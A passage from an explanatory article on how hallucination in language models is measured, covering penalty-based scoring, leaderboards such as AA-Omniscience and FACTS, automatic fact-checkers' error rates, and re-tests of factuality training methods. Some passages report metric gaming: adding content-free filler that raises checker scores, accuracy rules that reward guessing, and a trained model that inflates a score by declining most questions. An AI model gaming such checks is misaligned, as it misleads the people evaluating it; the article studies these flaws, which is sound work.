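*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. A 50% threshold gives a penalty of 1, which is the net score's rule, and a 90% threshold gives a penalty of 9. For 75% the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

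In the later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models the SimpleQA questions. They then tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention any scoring rule.

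| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Net score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the method based on accuracy but adopt it based on the net score. When the questions did state the scoring rule, the method improved both scores. With no penalty for errors, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

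This experiment is good evidence that scoring by accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence about where today's hallucinations come from. The team changed how it prompted and scored finished models, but did not train one model under each rule and compare them, so the share of hallucination that scoring explains remains unknown.

### Objections to stated penalties

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could therefore learn to decline when a test states a nine-point penalty for wrong answers, yet still guess when a patient asks an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, but reply that such tests give a model no information about which trade-off the designers want. AA-Omniscience falls between the two kinds of test because its instructions rank declining above a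 wrong answer without specifying the size of the difference.

Models also don't follow the stated rule very well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the experiment scored below zero when they answered normally, so each would have done better by declining every question. This could count as a success for the test, because it exposed the models' overconfidence. It also means that stating the rule in the prompt doesn't make up for a model's poor judgment of what it knows.

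The categories "right", "wrong" and "declined" are also crude. A date that is off by one year counts the same as an invented court case. "Probably 1912, but check" gives a reader more than "I don't know", but has no natural place in these categories. Long answers fit even less well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts a biography as an error whether it contains one falsehood or twenty, and acknowledges that degrees of hallucination would be more natural there.

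These are reasons to treat any single threshold as rough. They don't rescue plain accuracy, which also uses a threshold, namely zero.

### The threshold depends on the user

The right penalty depends on what a person gains from a correct answer and loses from a wrong one. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a correct one does good, and declining to answer does neither, the model should answer only when its confidence is above *k*/(1 + *k*). In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, *k* is zero and any guess is worthwhile. For a patient asking about a drug dose, a wrong answer might easily be 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the model should then answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

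The same calculation can rank models. When GPT-5.5 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33 and a hallucination rate of about 50%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 and a rate of 36%. That works out to about 55% of questions right and 22% wrong for Gemini, and about 46% right and 20% wrong for Opus. The next table shows the three models' scores at different penalties for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and the total scaled to 100 questions.

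| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 55 | 46 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 33 | 26 | 0 |
| 3 | −54 | −12 | −13 | 0 |
| 9 | −276 | −145 | −131 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first only if the penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero. Gemini leads at a penalty of 1, and Opus overtakes it somewhere above 3. At that point, all three score worse on these difficult questions than a model that declined to answer any of them. The models might have declined more often if their prompts had stated the higher penalties, so the bottom rows may somewhat understate how well they could score. But a user who doesn't state a penalty would get the behavior the table assumes.

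For the researcher in the earlier example, a right answer saves five minutes of checking and a wrong one takes two hours to repair, so *k* is 24 and the threshold is 96%. With that penalty, even Claude Fable 5.2's result on the revised questions comes to 79 − 24 × 12 = −209. If the researcher's questions were as hard as these, looking everything up would be faster than trusting the model. The published net score of 67 applies only to someone who loses exactly as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

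### Changing the questions

A score can also change because the questions change. In October 2026, AA-Omniscience v1.1 cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer separated strong models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result, and Artificial Analysis warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

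Removing easy questions affects the three scores differently. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 20. If the publisher removes 25 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 50% to 33% and its net score from 20 to −7. Its hallucination rate stays at 60%, because that rate is calculated only from the questions it got wrong or declined. Someone comparing the old and new net scores might conclude that the model had become worse, although its answers had not changed.

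Faulty reference answers, like those that SimpleQA Verified set out to remove from SimpleQA, do more damage under some scoring rules than others. Consider a very good model that truly gets 93 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 5. If the reference answers to three of the 93 are wrong, the checker will record 90 right and 5 wrong:

| Score | With correct references | With three faulty references |
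|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% |
| Net score | 91 | 85 |
| Hallucination rate | 2/7 = 29% | 5/10 = 50% |

Accuracy falls by three points. The net score falls by six, because each correct answer marked wrong scores −1 instead of +1. The hallucination rate nearly doubles. A small share of bad references therefore distorts hallucination rates most for the best models, which make few real errors. Expert-written labels can also be wrong, so the problem extends beyond questions written by models or crowd workers.

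The SimpleQA paper proposed subtracting points for wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues based their net score on that idea. Kalai and colleagues point out that others often report accuracy as the main SimpleQA result, contrary to its creators' intentions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

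### FACTS and the average of four tests

Google's FACTS leaderboard involves a further choice, because it combines several abilities in one number. The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on four tests: answering from a supplied document, answering questions about images, recalling facts from memory, and using a search engine. These are some of the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for 15 models:

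| Rank | Model | FACTS Score | Document | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| 5 | o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| 6 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Equal weights are a reasonable default, but few users need all four abilities equally. A law firm whose staff only ask about text could ignore the image test, and GPT-5 would narrowly overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67.7 to 67.1. A company that always supplies documents or web search might drop the memory test, which would raise Claude 4.5 Opus from sixth to fourth and move o3 from fifth to outside the top ten. Gemini 3 Pro would stay first in both cases, so the choice of weights matters much less to someone who only wants the best overall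 model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 3 Pro by about five points on documents.

The memory test has the same problem with declined questions as SimpleQA, because its headline score is accuracy. GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 68% and got about 16% wrong. The older o4-mini answered 20% correctly, declined only about 10% and got roughly 69% wrong. FACTS ranks o4-mini higher on this test, but under the net score GPT-5 mini would get about 0 and o4-mini about −49. Cheng and colleagues publish each model's rate of declining and its accuracy on attempted questions, but neither figure enters the FACTS Score.

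The FACTS Score penalizes omissions as well as false statements, so subtracting it from 100 does not give a rate of false statements. On the image test, an answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the reference facts, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5.1 avoided contradictions in 65% of its answers, but its accuracy was only 42% because many of those answers left out something essential. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts more often but also contradicted something more often, and its accuracy was higher, at 46%. Someone writing a product description from a photograph might prefer Gemini 3 Pro's fuller answers, while someone cataloging evidence for a court would probably prefer GPT-5.1's because fewer of them contain false statements. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four tests separately, and each has its own leaderboard.

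## Automatic checkers with equal scores and different errors

OpenAI's traffic figures and the public leaderboards both use a language model to decide which answers are wrong, so the checker's mistakes affect the published error rates. Developers often choose a checker by its score on a benchmark of human-labeled examples, but two checkers with equal scores can give very different error rates for the same model. In one test on summaries of broadcast interviews, people found at least one unsupported statement in 49% of a system's summaries. One checker flagged 19% of the summaries and another flagged 79%, although their benchmark scores on this data differed by only 0.3 points.

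### Five checkers on LLM-AggreFact

These figures come from *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), which compares five checkers on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. The benchmark combines 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim, so it tests how well checkers judge faithfulness. Two of the checkers were general OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo. The other three were smaller MiniCheck models trained specifically for this task.

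LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by balanced accuracy. If *D* is the detection rate (the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags) and *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags), then

balanced accuracy = (*D* + (1 − *F*)) / 2.

The two best checkers were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which scored 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo, which scored 76.2%. Flipping a coin would score 50%. When Godbole and Jia split one dataset into its four parts, making 14 subsets in all, and recomputed the averages, GPT-4-turbo was ahead, 76.9% to 76.7%.

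Despite these similar scores, the two checkers flagged quite different claims. To measure the overlap, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. The result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 subsets and below 65% on 9. If each checker flags 100 claims, an overlap of 50% means they have about 67 in common. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn how a model goes wrong would then see a third of the list change after switching checkers.

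Equal balanced accuracy can also hide opposite weaknesses. ExpertQA, one of the subsets below, contains long AI-written answers to specialists' questions.

| Subset | Checker | Balanced accuracy | *D* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 60.8% | 53% | 32% |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke | 60.0% | 67% | 47% |
| Interview summaries | GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 41% | 4% |
| Interview summaries | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 63% | 25% |

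### How checker errors change a reported rate

Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims. The checker flags a share *D* of these and a share *F* of the rest, so the error rate it reports is

*q* = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a model had a true error rate of 20% on material like ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo would flag 36% of its claims as errors (0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.32), and Bespoke would flag 51% (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.47). In both cases, over 70% of the flagged claims would be correct.

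The formula can also take the form

*q* = *F* + (*D* − *F*) × *p*,

where *D* − *F* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Balanced accuracy therefore determines how much the reported rate moves when the true rate changes, but *F* determines where it starts. On ExpertQA, *D* − *F* is only about 0.2. If a developer halved the model's true error rate from 20% to 10%, the rate reported by GPT-4-turbo would fall by just two points, from 36% to 34%. Someone who saw only those two figures might abandon a method that had removed half the errors.

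A checker reports the right rate only when its misses and false alarms cancel out, which happens at

*p* = *F* / (*F* + 1 − *D*).

On the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo's estimate would be correct if the true error rate were about 6%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's if it were about 40%. The systems' true error rates were between 18.6% and 20.4% of claims, so GPT-4-turbo underestimated every one and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated every one. For the system in the opening example, GPT-4-turbo flagged 6% of claims and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31%, when the true figure was 19%. The gap was wider for whole summaries, of which GPT-4-turbo failed 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 79%, because a single flagged claim is enough to fail a summary.

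### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows *D* and *F* can work backward from the reported rate to the true one:

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

For GPT-4-turbo in the ExpertQA example, this gives (0.362 − 0.32) / (0.53 − 0.32) = 0.20, the correct value. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs both rates, so a single agreement figure such as OpenAI's 75% is not enough.

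To estimate *D* and *F*, people label a sample of claims that the checker has also judged, called a calibration set. This adds uncertainty, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn into a confidence interval. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin either way is

1.96 / (*D* − *F*) × √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × *D*(1 − *D*)/*u* + (1 − *p*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*s* ),

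where *n* is the number of claims that only the checker judged, and *u* and *s* are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the calibration set. Running the checker on more claims shrinks only the first term. A weak checker enlarges the whole margin, because *D* − *F* is in the denominator.

For example, suppose the true error rate is 20%, the calibration set has 100 claims of each kind, and the number of other claims is practically unlimited. A good checker with *D* = 90% and *F* = 5% gives an estimate of 20% plus or minus 4 points. With GPT-4-turbo's rates on ExpertQA, the margin is 36 points, which makes the estimate useless. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 10,000 labeled claims. Labeling a random sample of about 250 of the model's claims would give the same precision without a checker.

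Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when using a corrected checker beats spending the same human effort on labeling alone. To meet it, a checker that is equally accurate on good and bad claims must be about 89% accurate when the true error rate is 20%, and about 96% accurate when it is 5%. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. These tests concern people's preferences, so they don't show whether the same models are accurate enough to check facts.

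### When the correction makes things worse

The correction works only if *D* exceeds *F*, the calibration set has enough claims of both kinds, and the human labels are correct. Most importantly, *D* and *F* must be the same for the new claims as for the calibration claims. The new model may have a different error rate, but the checker must be just as good at recognizing its errors.

Godbole and Jia tested the formula on answers by six systems. They estimated Bespoke's *D* and *F* from one system's claims, corrected the error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. Bespoke scores each claim and normally flags those below 0.5, so they also tried changing this threshold. The table shows the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points.

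| Material | No correction | Formula | Threshold set to match the true error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four kinds of material, largely because some of the systems used for calibration hardly ever made errors. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported. A sample of 500 such claims would contain about four errors, and *D* would be 75% if the checker caught three of them but 50% if it caught two. Calibrating on this system left the corrected rates off by 66 points on average. Calibrating on any of the four systems with an error rate of at least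 4.8% roughly halved how far off the estimates were on average. On the recent news summaries, though, the formula made the estimates worse no matter which system was used for calibration.

Choosing a threshold that gave the right error rate on the calibration claims made reported error rates more accurate on all four kinds of material, while choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made them less accurate on all four. Balanced accuracy gives errors half the weight even when they are rare, so it can favor a threshold that catches a few more errors but also raises many false alarms. A developer who tunes a checker for its leaderboard score may therefore make its reported error rates less accurate.

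Human labels are also less reliable than these calculations assume. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 117 mislabeled and another 159 ambiguous, about 16% in all. Their sample included 50 ExpertQA claims labeled "unsupported", but after the clean-up that category had only 29. Faulty labels therefore explain part of the checkers' low accuracy on ExpertQA, and the true values of *D* and *F* there may be better than those in the table.

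### Comparing two models

As with OpenAI's figures, rankings are often more reliable than absolute rates, because a checker whose *D* and *F* are the same for every model will rank the models correctly, given enough claims. But Godbole and Jia found that, on average over eight subsets, GPT-4-turbo misordered 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke misordered 20%.

A pair counts as "misordered" if its two error rates differ significantly, at the 5% level, under either the human labels or the checker's verdicts, but not both. On the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo's verdicts showed significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs where the human labels showed none. On the meeting summaries, its verdicts missed three of the five significant differences in the human labels. Neither GPT-4-turbo nor Bespoke showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. Some of the disagreement is due to chance,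 because a borderline difference can easily fall on either side of the 5% threshold.

A more serious problem is that *D* and *F* depend on which system wrote the claims. Two of the ExpertQA systems had nearly the same true error rate, 20.3% and 22.1%, yet GPT-4-turbo flagged 9.8% of the first one's claims and 52.8% of the second's. These figures imply false-alarm rates of at most 12% for the first system and at least 39% for the second, so the overall rate of 32% applies to neither. Correcting both flag rates with the overall *D* and *F* would give a negative error rate for the first system, which the formula's users would round up to 0%, and 99% for the second.

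The gap may come from how the systems produced their answers. In the first, GPT-4 wrote from passages it had already retrieved, while in the second, the system looked for sources after GPT-4 had written an answer. An answer written from a passage is more likely to repeat its wording, and Godbole and Jia found that checkers rely heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most heavily from the document. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. So a model that copies a sentence and changes one name may score higher than one that paraphrases correctly.

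Long documents cause a similar problem. Some checkers can read only short texts, so they compare the claim with one piece of the document at a time. A claim that combines facts from two distant paragraphs may have no single piece that supports it. When Godbole and Jia split documents into pieces of about 500 words, Bespoke's false-alarm rate on claims from Wikipedia rose from 16% to 36%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers use one pair of *D* and *F* values to compare two models. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The results below use Mistral Large as the checker, and a negative number means that Qwen appears better.

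| Method | Gemma's apparent lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same *D* and *F* for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate *D* and *F* | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error larger while still giving an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (*D* − *F* = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Correcting each model with its own values removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the checker only to refine the estimate, identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring *D* − *F* separately for each model before sharing a correction, and making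 weaker claims if it is low or differs between models.

This is an extreme case, because the checker was barely better than chance on one model's answers. But Fiedler also found false differences on math questions, where the checkers were better and the two models were nearly tied. A modest difference in *D* or *F* can most easily change the winner when the lead on a leaderboard is small.

The choice of checker can also change broader conclusions about models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied several kinds of checker to answers from 37 language models. As models got larger, their scores improved on some checkers and worsened on others. The Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored poorly on a measure of similarity to the source but well with a GPT-4 judge.

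Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the checkers with human labels on existing dialogues and answers. GPT-4 did best on average, scoring 0.74 where random guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one dialogue dataset but 0.49 on another. Two other measures labeled every response in two of the datasets a hallucination. Most of those responses were hallucinations, so these measures seemed to agree well with much better checkers. This apparent agreement is the "mirage" in the paper's subtitle. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, because a checker that flags every response scores only 50% on it.

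### Harmless edits and empty sentences

A good checker's score should rise when a factual error is corrected and stay about the same when a sentence is only reworded. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six checkers on both, using summaries that contained errors. People had already written minimally corrected versions, and GPT-4 produced paraphrases and simplifications meant to leave the facts unchanged. Five of the checkers were specialized, including a version of MiniCheck, and the sixth was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score consistency.

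Some of the specialized checkers' scores changed more after harmless edits than after real corrections. The scores from one of them, QuestEval, did not meaningfully improve after corrections. MiniCheck and another checker, UniEval, often gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negative, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors in its rewrites, but Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare. GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable at telling corrections from harmless edits.

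The researchers then tried to raise scores with text that had no factual content. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and settled on the fragment "the document discusses". By itself, this fragment scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the specialized checkers, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Adding it to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the errors did. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller ones.

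In one handpicked example, adding a statement that the summary followed from the document raised the score of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76 on the checker AlignScore. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim would go from failing to passing. Few people would add such a statement deliberately, but training a model to score well on one of these checkers could lead it to write more filler.

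GPT-4o-mini was barely affected by filler, but it evidently used information from its training as well as the document. In the earlier newsletter example, a faithfulness checker should accept the misprinted name and reject the true one. Ramprasad and Wallace ran a large test of this kind with altered Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported summary above the false but supported one in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. The effect is small overall, but it matters for documents that depart from common knowledge, such as a recently changed policy or a contract with unusual terms.

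### Answers with a known number of errors

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with reference answers mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each reference answer to make version A0, then changed more and more of the facts to make versions A1 to A4. A4 kept about 20% of the original facts.

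For the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?", A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A2 also changes the year to 1781. A3 makes Independence Day an unofficial event instead of a federal holiday, and A4 replaces British rule over the colonies with Spanish rule.

To validate the method, two evaluators compared the model's alterations with a human expert's for 20 of the questions, without knowing which were which. Of the 80 pairs at levels A1 to A4, 82.5% ended in a tie, and the model's versions did slightly better in the rest. The evaluators agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison supports using a language model to write the errors, but it doesn't show that each step is equally serious.

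Gharsallah and colleagues compared two designs, a model judge and a claim-based pipeline. The judge reads the answer alongside the reference answer and scores it. The pipeline splits the answer into claims, much as FActScore does, but it also splits the reference answer and checks the two sets of claims against each other. RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, uses one language model for both splitting and checking. Another version uses a language model to split the text and a small classifier to compare the claims. A correlation of −1 in the table means a perfect inverse relationship between the scores and the level of corruption.

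| Design | Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS pipeline | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Pipeline with classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Pipeline with classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
| Judge (best of six) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Judge (worst of six) | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |

Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of −0.86 means the judge ordered about 93% of pairs of versions correctly, compared with 97% or 98% for the RAGAS pipeline. Llama 3.3 did better in a pipeline than as a judge, so the design mattered as well as the choice of model.

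However, the test may favor pipelines because it varies the number of false claims, which is almost exactly what a pipeline counts. In the independence example, the first three altered versions still correctly name the British, so a judge could reasonably give them similar scores for answering the question. Another judge might give the lowest score after one serious error, so further errors could not lower it. A pipeline's score also depends on which claims it extracts and whether they are relevant, which matters more for longer answers.

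The two studies tested different properties, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Ramprasad and Wallace, who found a prompted model more reliable than specialized checkers. Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall when facts become false, but did not test harmless edits or filler, and a checker can pass either test and fail the other. The tools also differed, since most of the specialized checkers in the earlier study were not claim-based pipelines like RAGAS. GPT-4o-mini did well in both studies, as a judge in one and as the model inside a pipeline in the other. Neither study showed that a pipeline resists filler, and the version with a classifier may well be vulnerable, since similar classifiers were vulnerable in the earlier study.

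### Newer checkers and lower error rates

Most of these checkers are now old. Godbole and Jia used a January 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, and GPT-4o-mini came out later that year. The 2026 paper by Gharsallah and colleagues reports experiments from 2025. The formulas apply to any checker, but the values of *D* and *F* in these studies are a poor guide to today's best models.

Newer models appear to be better at this task. On Seo and colleagues' cleaned-up examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the two verdicts. Bespoke scored 81.2 and fell from second place before the clean-up to fifth of nine afterward. The clean-up may have favored general models somewhat, because people reviewed only examples where at least one such model had disagreed with the original label. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved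 11 of the 12 general models. A checker's error rates therefore apply only to a particular combination of model and prompt, and need to be measured again if either changes.

Recent models can still raise many false alarms. If the human labels were right, GPT-5.4's results in the grading experiment by Valjakka and colleagues amount to a false-alarm rate of 27%, even when the model was told to judge factual correctness. None of the studies discussed here measured *D* and *F* for the flagship models of late 2026.

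Checkers also have to improve as the models they check make fewer errors. Suppose a checker flags 95% of wrong claims (*D*) and 5% of correct ones (*F*), much better than any in Godbole and Jia's comparison. If 20% of a model's claims are wrong, the checker flags 23%, close to the true rate. If 1% are wrong, it flags 5.9%, and about five out of six flagged claims are false alarms.

A published error rate of 1% therefore requires a checker whose false-alarm rate on that material is about 1% or less. A developer can achieve this with a very accurate checker or with a lenient one that flags only obvious errors. If the checker catches 95% of errors, the true error rate is at most about 1.1%. If it catches 41%, as GPT-4-turbo did on the interview summaries, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. Without the detection rate, a reader can't tell which applies.

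## Five training methods re-tested with one long-form metric

Developers also use automatic checkers to train models. Typically, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores their factuality, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that their method cut the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks. But when another team rebuilt this method and four others and compared them on one small model, none of the trained models was substantially more factual than the original. Shorter training in the re-test explains some of the difference from the published results, but the results also depend heavily on how the metric scores a long answer.

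### Turning a long answer into one number

Most long-form metrics, including FActScore, check an answer claim by claim. In the original version of FActScore by Min and colleagues, human annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant to the prompt, which counted against the score. In the automatic version, a model checks only whether each claim is true, so a true but irrelevant claim can pass.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. It also rewrites vague claims and drops those it judges not worth checking. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE dropped some claims that could be checked, yet still extracted trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number". The paper's own metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, ignoring advice and opinions, and compares each with up to ten search results.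 A typical 14-sentence answer yields 23 claims and takes about 60 calls to models and search engines, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025).

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results contradict it or fail to settle it. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. The unsupported share can therefore greatly overstate how often the model is wrong.

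If an answer contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision *P* = *S* / *T*

recall *R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

*K* is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. *Core* (2024) points out that without the recall term, a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

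Suppose the evidence supports 12 of an answer's 24 claims, so precision is 0.5. If *K* is 20, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.55. If *K* is 10, the same answer has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

F1@*K* can also reward guessing. When *S* is below *K*, the score equals 2*S* / (*T* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above *S* / (*T* + *K*). In the example with *K* = 20, that threshold is 12/44, or 27%, so adding a claim with a 30% chance of being supported would raise the expected score even though the claim is probably unsupported.

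### Rebuilding the five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method's results in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues FactGRPO.

| Method | What earns a high score in training | Published result | Result in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
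| FLAME | a large share of supported claims | biography score up 5.6 points over standard training; preferred to the standard model 51% of the time | up 2.6 points; preferred 38% of the time |
| FactAlign | a high F1@100 | F1@100 up 24.8 points | down 2.6 points after retraining; up 2.7 with a model the developers had released |
| KnowRL | correct short answers, with some credit for declining | accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | up from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model |
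| FactGRPO | supported claims, with a small bonus for overall quality | biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | correct short answers, and declining when the model lacks the knowledge | precision up 1.2 points without its search stage | up 0.3 points |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the methods. The FactAlign retraining left out a set of general-purpose training data, and FactAlign's original developers had also found no gain without it. The FactGRPO run used only about a tenth of the published number of training steps.

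The KnowRL result reproduced, but the higher score does not mean the model knows more. The score excludes declined questions, and the released model declined 93% of the 500 questions, compared with 10% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A developer who used this score to find a more knowledgeable model would have chosen one that rarely answers.

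To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then applied each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on biographies, a set of general fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact, and two sets of short questions. The table shows the VeriScore results for biographies. The last two columns use a version of VeriScore that also has a language model filter out claims irrelevant to the prompt. "Untrained" means the model without any of the five methods.

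| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

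Only two of the long-form results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One is FAITH's filtered precision, which is high because FAITH's biographies average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They are probably this short because FAITH's training data consist of short answers to quiz-like questions. The other is FactGRPO's filtered F1, which is higher by only 0.017. This gain is no longer significant if *K* is 23 instead of 20.

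None of the methods produced significant gains on the short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 42% to 23% with FactGRPO and to 17% with FAITH. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly with FactGRPO, from 3.4% to 5.2%, but the model declined to answer far fewer questions, and its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% of all questions.

### Scoring the same answers differently

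Amatya and colleagues also rescored the models' answers in several ways, some of which changed the scores more than any of the training methods had.

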